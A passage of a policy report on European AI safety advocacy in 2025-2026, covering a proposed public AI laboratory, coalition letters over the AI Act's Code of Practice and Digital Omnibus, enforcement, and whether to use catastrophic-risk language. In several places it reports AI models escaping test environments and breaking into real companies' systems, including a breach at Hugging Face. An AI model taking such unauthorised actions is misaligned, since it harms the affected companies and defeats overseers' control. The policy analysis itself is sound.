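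The case against a public laboratory is harder to attribute, because no prominent European safety organisation seems to have campaigned against one specifically. It is largely an inference from what advocates say about other developers. FLI's open letter of March 2023, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, warned of an "out-of-control race" and asked every laboratory to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was not about a European laboratory, but its reasoning would apply to one too.

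The history of OpenAI and Anthropic gives the objection some support. OpenAI began as a non-profit that promised to benefit humanity, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted a stronger focus on safety. Both now compete to release the most capable models. CFG's institute would have answered to governments instead of investors, but governments can also want to win, and European leaders have called both for accelerating AI development and for pacing it. At a Paris summit in December 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron said Europeans had no choice but to accelerate and that "we can win this race", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Less than three months earlier, von der Leyen had called for pacing frontier models, as Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports.

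How much a laboratory would add to the race depends on its size. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026), an automated summary of a French news article, puts EFAI's computing capacity at 100 million chip-hours a year. If that figure is right, EFAI would have the equivalent of about 11,400 chips running day and night, around 1% of the number OpenAI expected to have by the end of 2025. The private commitments average €160 million a year, while CFG itself cited an estimate that from 2027 only organisations with billion-dollar budgets could afford frontier training. EFAI is therefore unlikely to put much pressure on the leading American developers by training larger models.

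A small laboratory could matter more if its researchers found a much more efficient way to build AI, which is a reason to study new architectures. But they might publish the method, and richer competitors could then use it at once. The laboratory is least likely to speed up the race if it has little success, but then it also brings Europe little influence.

The case for building a European frontier model also depends on whether Europe needs one to understand frontier risks. Much of the expertise can be gained without one, since researchers can study the inner workings of downloadable models and officials can learn to evaluate other companies' models. But a method that changes training from the beginning may need testing at full scale, and few groups outside those companies could do that without their own computing centre. Europe's dependence on American models is a separate reason to build,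 because evaluation skills alone would not end that dependence.

### Access, standing and effort

After its first report, CFG discussed the plan with European institutions, national governments and companies. The blueprint includes thanks to Eva Maydell, a Bulgarian member of the European Parliament from the centre-right European People's Party, the Parliament's largest group, for input or written feedback. Nothing in the public record links this access to a vote or a decision on the systemic-risk rules.

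The proposals probably also improved CFG's standing. Critics often complain that Europe only regulates what others invent, and that complaint is harder to make against an organisation with a €35 billion plan for public AI investment. But CFG also accepted part of the complaint. Its blueprint begins from the premise that the EU leads in AI regulation but has failed to develop an industry, which readers could easily take as a reason to put less effort into regulation.

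Five authors worked on the blueprint over five months, at most about 25 months of one person's work, which was probably a small share of staff time at the Centre for Future Generations. The timing was inconvenient because the work overlapped with the drafting of the Code of Practice. But advocating investment did not replace the centre's other work, as its later preparedness plan shows. CeSIA likewise kept asking for strict enforcement after Segerie had helped make the case for a multinational laboratory.

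The investment may have a larger effect later, if Europe succeeds, because European governments find the systemic-risk rules easier to support while those rules mostly bind American companies. Germany, France and Italy, which opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023, are now founders of EFAI. Article 2 of the AI Act exempts models that developers build and use solely for scientific research, so EFAI's early work may fall outside the rules. But once the laboratory or a spin-off company wants to put a powerful model on the market, these governments will have a financial interest in how strictly the AI Office applies Article 55.

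## Alliances with rights groups, lawmakers, scientists and businesses

The safety organisations were too small to defend the systemic-risk rules alone. Rights groups could bring dozens of organisations to a campaign, Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) could question the Commission, and prominent scientists could attest to the danger. Small companies could explain that strict duties on large developers helped them. These allies had different goals, and the open letters of 2025 and 2026 are the best public record of which of them were willing to sign together.

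### Who signed which letter

| Date | Sent to | Demand | Main reasons | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Virkkunen | Make providers assess risks to rights and democracy | The AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes them | Seven current or former MEPs and a former Spanish minister, all negotiators of the Act |
| Spring 2025 | Virkkunen | The same, plus risks of child abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | These harms already occur, and smaller companies would inherit the work | Rights, children's and writers' groups, academics, Pour Demain, The Future Society |
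| 9 July 2025 | Virkkunen and two other commissioners | Neither delay nor reopen the AI Act | Rights, consumer trust, legal certainty | 42 rights, consumer and other civil society groups, The Future Society, nine experts |
| April 2026 | Parliament and national governments | Reject the Digital Omnibus on AI | No impact assessment, weaker protection from high-risk systems | 40 rights and civil society groups |
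| 18 May 2026 | Commission | Give the AI Office enough resources | Its staffing does not match its tasks | Five MEPs |
| 9 July 2026 | Von der Leyen and Virkkunen | Use the new enforcement powers actively and early | Credibility depends on penalties | SaferAI, CeSIA and other organisations, scientists, MEPs |

The rights groups and the lawmakers each formed a fairly stable coalition. Half of the 40 organisations that signed in April 2026 had also signed in July 2025, and four of the five MEPs who wrote in May 2026 had signed the negotiators' letter fourteen months earlier. The safety organisations joined different campaigns at different times, and none of the six signed the April 2026 letter. A missing signature is hard to interpret, though, because the organisers may never have asked the group to sign.

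### The dispute over the third draft of the Code

The first draft of the Code of Practice put six kinds of systemic risk in a single list. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, describes how the next two drafts changed this. The second draft created two tiers, with nuclear risks and loss of oversight in the first and risks to fundamental rights and public security in the second, as "additional risks for consideration". The third draft, published in March 2025, kept the tiers but gave the second an even more tentative name and moved large-scale illegal discrimination into it, as Google and Microsoft had asked. Providers would have to assess the severe safety risks but could choose whether to examine the others.

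Negotiators of the AI Act protested within weeks. They were seven current and former MEPs from four political groups, ranging from the centre-right to the Greens, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the national governments during Spain's Council presidency. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their objection that assessing risks to rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". They warned that a widely used model could manipulate elections or help a foreign government interfere in them, which could disrupt the economy as well as democracy. They also argued that a code of practice could not narrow what Parliament and governments had agreed, citing EU case law that reserves a law's essential rules for the legislature. They urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

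The legal disagreement was about what makes a risk systemic. The Act's definition begins with risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. On the narrower reading, a risk counts only if it comes from those capabilities, which would usually exclude biased text and fake nude images because much weaker models can produce them. The negotiators replied that the same definition lists fundamental rights among the things a systemic risk can harm. They also pointed out that the Commission can apply the systemic-risk rules to a model because of its reach, which can make ordinary bias a serious problem for society. The opening words of the definition favour the narrower reading, but the mention of fundamental rights would have very little effect if providers could always ignore them.

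Rights groups followed with their own letter, CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*, which cited the international scientific report on AI safety. That report described biased outputs, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as well-established harms of general-purpose AI. Its chair, Yoshua Bengio, was also one of the experts leading work on the Code's safety chapter. The rights groups saw little sense in letting companies decide whether to address harms that were already happening. A defender of the draft could answer that the Code was most useful where other laws were weakest. Discrimination and child abuse material are already illegal, but few other rules require a developer to check whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon.

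The chairs had defended their approach by arguing that compliance would be easier because many companies already used a similar safety framework. Safety advocates used much the same argument to show that the rules were light. The argument was less helpful to rights groups, who replied that only one of the company frameworks the chairs had cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child abuse content, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. A Code that mostly formalises existing practice will therefore protect people better against catastrophic risks than against rights violations, because the companies wrote their frameworks to address catastrophic risks.

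Two of the six safety organisations, Pour Demain and The Future Society, signed the rights groups' letter. The other four, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), SaferAI, CeSIA and the Centre for Future Generations, did not sign it. None of the four appears to have opposed it, and FLI had included discrimination in its list of dangers in 2023. But they had less reason to protest, because the draft kept the risks they cared about most on the mandatory list.

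Pour Demain and The Future Society gave up little by signing the letter, because the signatories asked the drafters to add risks and did not ask them to remove loss of control or weapons. The letter also supported safety advocates' long-standing demand for independent testing. The signatories warned that outside evaluators would examine only the risks a provider had chosen to identify, making their tests less useful for every kind of harm. They added that providers could withhold information about the other risks from companies building on their models.

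The protest had some effect. Under the final Code, signatories must always manage four severe risks, including loss of control and cyberattacks. For other dangers, such as child abuse material and harm to mental health, they must analyse whether the risk is systemic. This is stronger than a voluntary list because providers can no longer skip the analysis, but they can still conclude that a risk is not systemic. Torchio and Goodger were therefore too generous when they welcomed the Code for no longer ranking systemic risks, though they also wanted the next revision to add discrimination to its list of risks.

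Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, the two MEPs who lead the Parliament's working group on AI, accepted the result as a compromise. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reports that they called it a "first level of protection" but worried about how the Commission would implement it. Safety advocates kept all four of their main risks and gained a Code that the Act's negotiators were willing to defend. Rights groups gained a duty to investigate, but its value depends on how closely the AI Office checks the answers.

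### The campaigns against delay and the Omnibus

The next large letter, from the digital rights network European Digital Rights (EDRi), went out on 9 July 2025, the day before the Commission published the final Code. Forty-three organisations, including Amnesty International, the consumer federation BEUC and a public-sector trade union, signed the *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025). They argued that nobody had shown deregulation was necessary or would work. They also pointed to the first omnibus, on corporate sustainability, which they thought had gone far beyond its stated aims.

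Rights groups, like safety organisations, had reframed their arguments to fit the new agenda. The signatories described putting consumers and fundamental rights first as Europe's "real competitive advantage".

The Future Society was the only one of the six to sign. Part of the letter was awkward for it, because the signatories noted that civil society had criticised the Code as heavily influenced by industry, and The Future Society had spent months trying to strengthen the Code and keep the Commission from diluting it. Still, thinking the Code too weak is compatible with opposing a delay to the law behind it.

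The signatories also asked the Commission to set up the Act's Advisory Forum. The Forum had met twice by November 2026, according to Uuk, and its non-commercial co-chair came from an organisation that had signed the letter. The Act already required the Forum, so the letter may only have added pressure, but the Forum gave rights groups a permanent way to comment on enforcement.

The Omnibus then separated the two movements. In April 2026, 40 groups asked the Parliament and national governments to reject it entirely, in a letter published by Amnesty International as *Open Letter* and by EDRi as *Open Letter Safeguard AI Act* (2026). They complained that the Commission had produced no impact assessment. They feared that bodies protecting fundamental rights would find it harder to get documents directly from companies, and that patients would have less protection from medical AI. The Commission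 had also proposed ending the duty to register systems in a public database when their providers judged them not to be high-risk. The Parliament and the governments had restored that duty in their negotiating positions, but required less information in each entry.

Rights groups found other partners for this campaign. CADE's *Open letter urges EU lawmakers to retain AI Act transparency safeguard* describes a separate appeal about the database by more than 50 organisations and experts, including trade unions. HOPE (2026), the European hospital federation, published another letter about AI in regulated products such as medical devices and toys. The Ada Lovelace Institute, Access Now and BEUC signed it.

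The 40 groups' April letter asking lawmakers to reject the Omnibus did not mention frontier models, which probably explains why no safety organisation signed it. The safety organisations were also trying to show that their rules could coexist with simplification, and the Centre for Future Generations had recommended streamlining digital law. Opposing the whole Omnibus would have undermined that message. But rights groups may be less eager to help if a later omnibus threatens Article 55, because the safety organisations did not sign their letter.

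### Lawmakers and scientists behind stronger enforcement

The July 2026 letter brought together safety organisations, scientists and lawmakers just before the Commission gained its powers to enforce the rules. The signatories included Bengio, Stuart Russell and several MEPs, according to CERNAI, a University of Pavia research centre whose director also signed. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reports that dozens of AI experts signed. The signatories wanted the AI Office to act as soon as it had concerns about a model.

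Chloé Touzet, policy lead at SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Tech Policy Press that she expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. SaferAI therefore wanted its request on the record before the first decisions, "not as after-the-fact criticism". The signatories asked the Commission to use its powers "with confidence and resolve" and argued that the regime would not be credible without penalties in appropriate cases. American pressure made the request politically difficult. After the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under its competition rules for digital markets, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies.

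Bengio and Russell had spent decades doing AI research, which gave the campaign an authority that lobbyists lack. Bengio had helped write the chapter he now wanted the Commission to enforce, so he was not a fully independent signatory. That does not make his advice wrong, and few people knew better what the chapter required. Russell also signed the letter to EU heads of government that November.

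MEPs had their own reason to support enforcement, since a law they had negotiated would achieve little if the Commission did not use it. They also depended on the Commission for information. After the Hugging Face breach, Benifei complained to The Next Web that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Safety organisations could give lawmakers technical advice and public support, and lawmakers could demand answers from the Commission that it might not give to a small nonprofit.

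These allies agreed most fully on the need for more staff at the AI Office, which was easy to agree on because nobody had to decide which risks those staff would investigate first. The five MEPs who wrote to the Commission in May came from several political groups, and they warned that the AI Office's resources did not appear to match the scale and complexity of its tasks. Pour Demain, which had studied the same problem, recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The signatories of the 25 June 2025 letter had also asked for more staff, and Torchio and Goodger compared the AI Office unfavourably with the UK AI Security Institute, which had 250 employees.

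Touzet told Tech Policy Press that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few providers developing the most capable models. She suggested cyber risks as a possible starting point, and warned against neglecting biological risks and loss of control just because they had produced no visible warning. That is a sensible way to use a small team if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. But it could leave little time to check whether providers had looked properly for risks such as discrimination, a duty the rights groups had just won. Enforcement priorities could thus bring back the third draft's two tiers without any change to the Code.

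Liability rules could unite a wider group. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, to the regret of the rights and consumer groups that signed the July letter that year. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes an October 2026 podcast episode in which Benifei argued for a new European approach and Risto Uuk of FLI discussed emerging risks. Liability rules would help a person harmed by a biased system and could make a developer more careful with a dangerous one. They are less useful against the worst disasters, because the damage could exceed what any company can pay.

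### Small companies as possible allies

The claim that strict duties on model providers help small companies is more convincing when small companies make it, as the European DIGITAL SME Alliance did. The alliance represents a network of about 45,000 small and medium-sized technology companies. While lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act, it opposed large technology companies' attempts to keep general-purpose AI out of the law. Its *General-Purpose AI fit for European small-scale innovators* called for balanced duties along the value chain, on the practical grounds that many small developers depended on AI services from a handful of companies.

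The Alliance later asked for a delay, but only for high-risk systems. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen, dates from when those rules were still due to apply in August 2026. The Alliance wanted the Commission to wait until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were ready. Sandboxes let companies test products under a regulator's supervision. It reported that:

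- Only 15 of the 45 technical standards had been published.
- Only one member state had a working sandbox.
- Only eight of the 27 had designated the authorities that would supervise the market.

None of these problems gave the Alliance a reason to seek a delay to the model rules. Providers of frontier models could follow the Code while they waited for standards, and the AI Office would supervise them whether or not national governments had appointed their own authorities. The chief executives who asked for a "clock-stop" in July 2025 wanted it to cover the model duties too. The Alliance's narrower letter was much better for safety advocates because it showed that an association could demand relief for small companies without touching Article 55.

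The same letter put the Alliance in conflict with rights groups, who opposed any delay. In July 2025 those groups had blamed industry for the late standards and objected to rewarding it with more time. The Alliance replied, in effect, that small companies would suffer for a problem they had not caused, because they could not afford large legal teams to guess what compliance meant. Both complaints can be fair if larger companies have more influence over the standards. Safety organisations had reason not to take sides, since they wanted help from both groups. The final Omnibus postponed most high-risk duties to December 2027 or August 2028, which gave the Alliance more time than the minimum it had requested.

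The European DIGITAL SME Alliance moved closer to the safety organisations after the Hugging Face breach. In *Europe cannot defend itself with AI models it does not own*, it pointed out that nearly everything known about the attack came from OpenAI, the company responsible. There was a second account only because Hugging Face had detected the intrusion itself. "Self-reporting by the party at fault is not verification," the Alliance wrote, and it criticised the Commission's public silence. This argument supports an active AI Office more directly than anything the Alliance had written about small firms' paperwork.

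The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *U.S. restrictions on Frontier AI access are a wake-up call for Europe* shows where the Alliance's interests differ from those of many safety advocates. The Alliance wants Europe to own advanced models. When the US government restricted access to Anthropic's models in June 2026, the Alliance's president, Oliver Grün, called technological sovereignty a requirement for economic security. A small company whose product runs on a frontier model can want the developer to test the model thoroughly and still be alarmed if a regulator withdraws it from the market.

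Other business groups were harder to recruit. The digital associations that wanted a simpler Code called its third draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step", according to Agence Europe, while rights groups attacked the same draft for asking too little. ACT, an association of app developers that Apple has helped to fund, warned that unpredictable procedures could discourage small companies from using the Code. It wanted duties to scale with an organisation's size. That would help many harmless start-ups, but safety advocates care more about a model's capabilities than the size of its developer.

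The appliedAI Institute for Europe, a non-profit that trains start-ups and public institutions, took a friendlier view and welcomed the third draft of the code. Its paper *Toward a Code of Practice for GPAI Models that supports Downstream providers* assessed the draft from the position of companies that build on other people's models. The institute wanted to make compliance cheaper and faster and to encourage trustworthy AI. An organisation like this can support clear information from model providers, but it has no particular reason to use its influence to push for tests for biological-weapons risks.

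Safety advocates therefore had one useful business ally and several possible partners on narrower questions. The Alliance defended duties on large developers in its own statements, but it did not sign any of the 2025 letters on the Code or against delay, and press accounts of the July 2026 letter mention no business association. Advocates could fairly cite the Alliance as evidence that some small companies wanted strict upstream rules, but not that European business as a whole did.

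### Working through an established think tank

Safety organisations also contributed to other people's publications. Torchio and Goodger thanked experts from Pour Demain and FLI for "valuable contributions" to their September 2025 brief for the European Policy Centre. The Centre works on many areas of EU policy, so its recommendations can reach officials who would not read a paper from an AI safety group. The Centre gained specialist knowledge of a technical document that few people had followed through four drafts.

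The brief presented the Code in the language of the competitiveness agenda. Torchio and Goodger argued that it would help Europe become a leading "AI continent" by reducing companies' administrative burden and making compliance more certain. But they wanted the next revision to be stricter, requiring providers to send the AI Office interim reports before releasing a model and restoring the whistleblower protections that the drafters had removed from the final text. The brief also asked for broader coverage of fundamental rights and copyright, so it included something for each of the three civil society groups that Caroli had described during the Code talks.

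The request for reports before release comes closest to the safety organisations' concerns. Torchio and Goodger worried that regulators might learn about a dangerous capability too late to keep the model off the market. Late reporting is a real weakness, because a model can cause harm before its release, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face ten months later. But they went too far in writing that the final Code no longer had any safeguards during development. Providers must still test their models at fixed points while building them, even though the AI Office may not see the full results until release.

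The acknowledgement does not show who suggested which recommendation, and Torchio and Goodger may have reached the same conclusions without help. They disclosed the contributions on the first page, so readers can judge the connection. Without that disclosure, officials might count the brief as independent confirmation of what Pour Demain and FLI were already telling them.

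## The dispute over catastrophic-risk language

Safety advocates who defend the same rules disagree about how openly to tell officials that AI systems could escape human control or even cause human extinction. Some think these warnings make officials in Brussels less willing to listen, and that advocates can win the same duties with other arguments. Others think that leaving the warnings out hides the reason for the rules, so officials might repeal the rules once they look costly or be unprepared when something goes wrong.

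The Commission once used the strongest version of this language. In her September 2023 State of the Union speech, von der Leyen quoted a statement by AI scientists and company heads that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". At the Paris summit in February 2025, her main announcement was money for computing centres. In autumn 2026, she and other officials began to speak publicly about AI systems escaping control.

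### The case for quieter language

The argument for quieter language is that officials who meet lobbyists every day can't check every claim, so they have to decide whom to believe. A prediction of human extinction is extreme and can't be verified in advance, so it may make everything else the speaker says less credible. A warning about criminals who steal a model or use it to attack hospitals supports much of Article 55, and officials can accept it without first accepting a theory about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

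Officials had heard reasons to distrust such theories. An analysis of EU policy by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, cited a warning by its researcher Matt O'Shaughnessy that "hype over AI superintelligence could lead policy astray". He feared that the hype would divert attention and resources from more pressing problems and serve the interests of powerful actors.

Talk of catastrophe can also cause diplomatic problems. Uuk notes that Trump has dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". A European official who wants the United States to join an international agreement has good reason to talk about security incidents instead.

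The Centre for Future Generations' preparedness plan, for example, used more restrained language. It recommended even basic safety research partly because the research would give Europe more influence over global standards.

*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of experts wrote in a personal capacity, similarly combines "economic strength" with protection from "AI-enabled shocks". Uuk says one of the experts presented it in November to the AI Board, where national governments coordinate their work on the AI Act. The moderate wording did the experts no harm there, but the board might have considered a blunter text too, especially after that summer's incidents.

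Advocates who use wording like this may not disagree with those who use stronger words. Public statements are also a poor guide to how many advocates favour milder language, because an organisation that avoids the word "extinction" for tactical reasons has little to gain by saying so.

### The case for naming the danger

In September 2025, CeSIA's director, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, said the goal was "not to react after a major incident occurs" but to prevent large and possibly irreversible harm, according to holo.mg's *Global Call for AI Red Lines to End Big Tech Impunity* (2025). It is hard to argue for prevention without describing the harm. Trust and sovereignty are reasons to have rules for AI models, but they don't give officials a reason to prepare for an event that has never happened.

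Some invented numbers illustrate the worry about repeal. Suppose the systemic-risk rules cost 15 providers €1 million a year each, or €15 million in total. If the chance of a €1 trillion AI disaster is one in a thousand each year, and the rules reduce that chance by a tenth, their expected benefit is 0.001 × 0.1 × €1 trillion, or €100 million a year.

An official who never hears about the disaster weighs the €15 million cost only against whatever the rules add to trust or sovereignty. If those benefits are small, repeal looks sensible. But an official who hears about the disaster and puts its yearly chance at one in 100,000 gets an expected benefit of only €1 million, and may also want repeal. Naming the danger therefore helps the case for the rules only if the listener finds it plausible.

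CeSIA's *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* ("Who benefits from simplifying the rules?") raised a related worry about the Digital Omnibus. It called the delay to the high-risk rules a dangerous precedent that could encourage further demands to loosen EU law. The systemic-risk rules could be weakened in the same way if officials forgot why they existed. The European Parliament briefing that illustrated systemic risk without mentioning weapons or loss of control shows how easily that reason can be left out, although nothing connects the omission to the way advocates lobbied.

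Safety researchers discussed a similar concern on LessWrong, an online forum, in spring 2025. The post *The EU Is Asking for Feedback on Frontier AI Regulation* encouraged them to answer a Commission consultation on the model rules. The poster feared that the rules would address "PR risk", such as copyright and vaguely defined bias, but neglect existential risk, and that companies might then comply only for show.

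A commenter from a safety organisation that supported the Code of Practice disagreed, pointing out that the third draft already listed loss of control and weapons of mass destruction among the risks providers had to assess. The commenter thought it would be easier to argue that AI safety was over-represented in the EU. The poster replied that the draft was still vague about misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend, and did not mention interpretability. The commenter answered that interpretability techniques were not yet good enough to make mandatory.

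This exchange weakens the claim that toning down talk of catastrophic risk hides the purpose of the rules. The Code kept loss of control as a risk while politicians were talking about growth, and providers that sign the Code must assess that risk whatever reasons advocates give for the rules in public. Still, few officials outside the AI Office are likely to read the Code closely.

Another participant in the thread saw little value in European rules. That person expected overly strict rules to drive the leading developers out of the EU, damaging Europe's competitiveness and discouraging other countries from regulating. Even people who worried about AI takeover could share Draghi's concern about the cost of regulation.

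### How far the organisations have split

The organisations have not split neatly into two camps. ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, and PauseAI, which wants an international pause, use much blunter language than a typical Brussels policy paper. In March 2026 both endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), along with the Future of Life Institute (FLI), whose Brussels staff also write comments on enforcement procedures. American trade unions and religious groups signed too. The declaration's stated aim was to keep humans in charge of AI, which groups could support whether or not they thought extinction was likely.

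Some organisations use both kinds of language. In September 2025, CeSIA, The Future Society and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines, in which more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable limits on unacceptable AI risks by the end of 2026. Two months earlier, The Future Society had signed the letter that described consumer protection and fundamental rights as Europe's "real competitive advantage".

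Enrico Letta, a former Italian prime minister, signed the red-lines call. His 2024 report on the EU's single market, like Draghi's report, had helped shape the competitiveness agenda. His support for the call shows that a person can want both faster growth in Europe and a ban on the most dangerous uses of AI.

CeSIA's newsletter of July 2026 combines the two approaches in a single article. CeSIA called the escape of OpenAI's models a "foretaste" of far more serious accidents, and then answered three economic complaints:

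- **Slow adoption:** The AI Act imposes nothing on users, so it will not slow the spread of AI.
- **Europe's lag:** The Act did not exist when ChatGPT appeared, so it can't explain why Europe was already behind.
- **Innovation:** Aviation developed because of safety standards, and not in spite of them.

The reply about Europe's lag is the strongest, though other EU laws already existed when ChatGPT appeared. The claim that users face no duties is true of the model rules, but employers that use high-risk systems will have some. CeSIA also blamed daily AI incidents on the lack of mandatory independent evaluation, a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Alarming language risks this kind of exaggeration, and an official who notices it may doubt the rest of the argument.

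Blunt language has not shut CeSIA out of official work. Segerie gave a talk titled "Are We Losing Control?", and ai-phi's announcement of it describes CeSIA as an official evaluator for the AI Act. One case doesn't prove that officials are indifferent to tone, since they may value CeSIA's technical skills enough to overlook its bluntness.

Safety advocates' language differs partly because their demands differ. As Boero (2026) reported in *Une marche pour arrêter la course à l'IA va traverser Paris*, the French group Pause IA called a march for 14 November 2026 from the American embassy in Paris to the Chinese one, to demand a treaty to stop the AI race. An advocate can defend model testing as a cybersecurity measure, but would find it very difficult to defend a worldwide halt as a way to make European companies more competitive. Safety advocates can therefore win some of what they want with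 quieter arguments, but probably not their most far-reaching demands.

### Objections from outside the safety field

In a November 2025 letter, more than 70 AI scientists asked von der Leyen to withdraw her statement that she expected AI to approach human reasoning "next year". She had made it that May in a speech about the EU budget, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The scientists accused her of promoting technology companies' "AI hype" and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence. One signatory, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that the Commission risked wasting public funds and proposing harmful policies "in the midst of a dangerous bubble".

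The letter was about a forecast, not the duties on frontier models, and a politician who expects human-level AI soon might want to subsidise it, regulate it or both. But warnings about loss of control also depend on forecasts of AI's capabilities, so anyone who thinks the forecasts are marketing will probably distrust the warnings too.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI within a year. It said progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, and that planners should prepare for different scenarios. The forecast has held up better than the scientists' criticism that it was "hype". By the following autumn, AI models had broken into real companies' systems without anyone ordering them to. The request for impartial evidence was still reasonable, since officials who rely on companies' claims may be badly wrong next time, even if they were right this time.

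Other critics accept that the danger may be real but distrust the companies that warn about it. Writing for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) urges readers in *Is AI really getting out of control?* to take Anthropic's warning seriously, but not to let it entrench American laboratories or escalate rivalry with China. The Brussels editor Georgi Gotev points out in EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?* (2026) that the laboratories also wanted Washington to restrict the downloadable models that undercut their prices.

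According to Slashdot's *Mistral CEO Says US AI Safety Debate Masks Competitors' 'Negligence'* (2026), Mistral head Arthur Mensch accused leading AI companies of using the safety debate to cover up their own negligence. This is partly a competitor's complaint, but it also supports enforcement, because if companies have been negligent, a regulator has good reason to check their work.

European safety organisations can partly answer such suspicions, because they want duties that bind the companies issuing the warnings. But they can't control how others use the same language. An American developer can argue against open models using the same warning that CeSIA uses to argue for independent testing.

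In September 2026, the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, warned in *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* that the discussion was "becoming divisive". It described some people's fear of AI-made weapons and of systems that pursue their own goals and improve themselves. Advocates who keep to ordinary security arguments can take this warning as support for their approach. However, the division may have grown because the dangers had become harder to ignore, in which case softer wording would not remove it.

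### Which wording persuades people

The best experimental evidence concerns the public, not officials. In a 2025 PNAS paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich reported three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against O'Shaughnessy's worry about distraction, at least for the public. Officials might still be distracted, because a small regulator that spends more time on one risk has less for others.

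In the same experiments, people worried more about immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of what they had read. Advocates who want public support may therefore do better to start with harms people already recognise. The experiments did not test whether any wording increased support for rules like Article 55.

ControlAI's British campaign statement explicitly mentions the risk of extinction, and more than 100 members of the UK's parliaments had supported the campaign by December 2025. This is evidence against the idea that politicians stop listening when they hear the word "extinction". But nobody offered a similar group of lawmakers a milder statement for comparison, and signing a statement is much easier for a politician than enforcing a rule against a large American company.

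Other figures show what people want but not which words persuade them. CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l'IA* reports that only 8% of French people want AI to speed up. CeSIA also analysed 1,534 contributions to a United Nations consultation on AI governance. It found that 73% mentioned safety and that binding measures were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. But people who answer such consultations are unusually interested in the subject, and "safety" can mean much more than preventing a catastrophe.

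### The return of loss-of-control language in 2026

Officials changed how they spoke after the incidents of summer 2026. After disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, Google reported in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. At about the same time, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a pause so that safety research could catch up, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed the idea. European politicians could now cite real events and the companies' own leaders when discussing loss of control.

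In her State of the Union speech of 16 September, von der Leyen spoke of agents escaping their environments and AI systems that might one day improve themselves. Five days later, leaders of 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Finland and Norway led the initiative. France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*.

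Henna Virkkunen repeatedly referred to agents that had escaped their test environments. Risto Uuk of FLI told Jahangir that she had "spoken a lot about loss of control", including on Finnish television. In November, Virkkunen warned that incidents such as the Hugging Face breach were often international and likely to happen again.

The officials mostly used this language to defend the law they already had. Virkkunen told Finnish viewers that the AI Act was ready for such incidents, and AFP's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) reports the same confidence elsewhere in the EU. Their defence of the law helped safety advocates, who wanted to keep the rules, but it also gave the Commission a reason to do nothing more. Hamish Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Soares that existing safeguards against AI threats were "entirely inadequate".

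The language that returned was also milder than that of 2023. Von der Leyen and Virkkunen talked about escape, hacking and deception more than extinction. In an essay that Uuk summarises, Kristo Lehtonen of the Finnish innovation fund Sitra argued that the important question was whether people would keep the ability to understand and control AI, not whether AI would wipe out humanity. This wording is easier for officials to use because it describes something a regulator can test.

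### The Paris Call and the November letter

On 9 November Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six countries and ten AI companies signed it, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, whose head had criticised the safety debate six weeks earlier. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

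Macron spoke of "real risks to our collective security", but the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) also uses the language of economic growth. Its signatories call AI an unprecedented driver of economic, scientific and social progress, and they describe their ambition as laying the foundations for "safe adoption".

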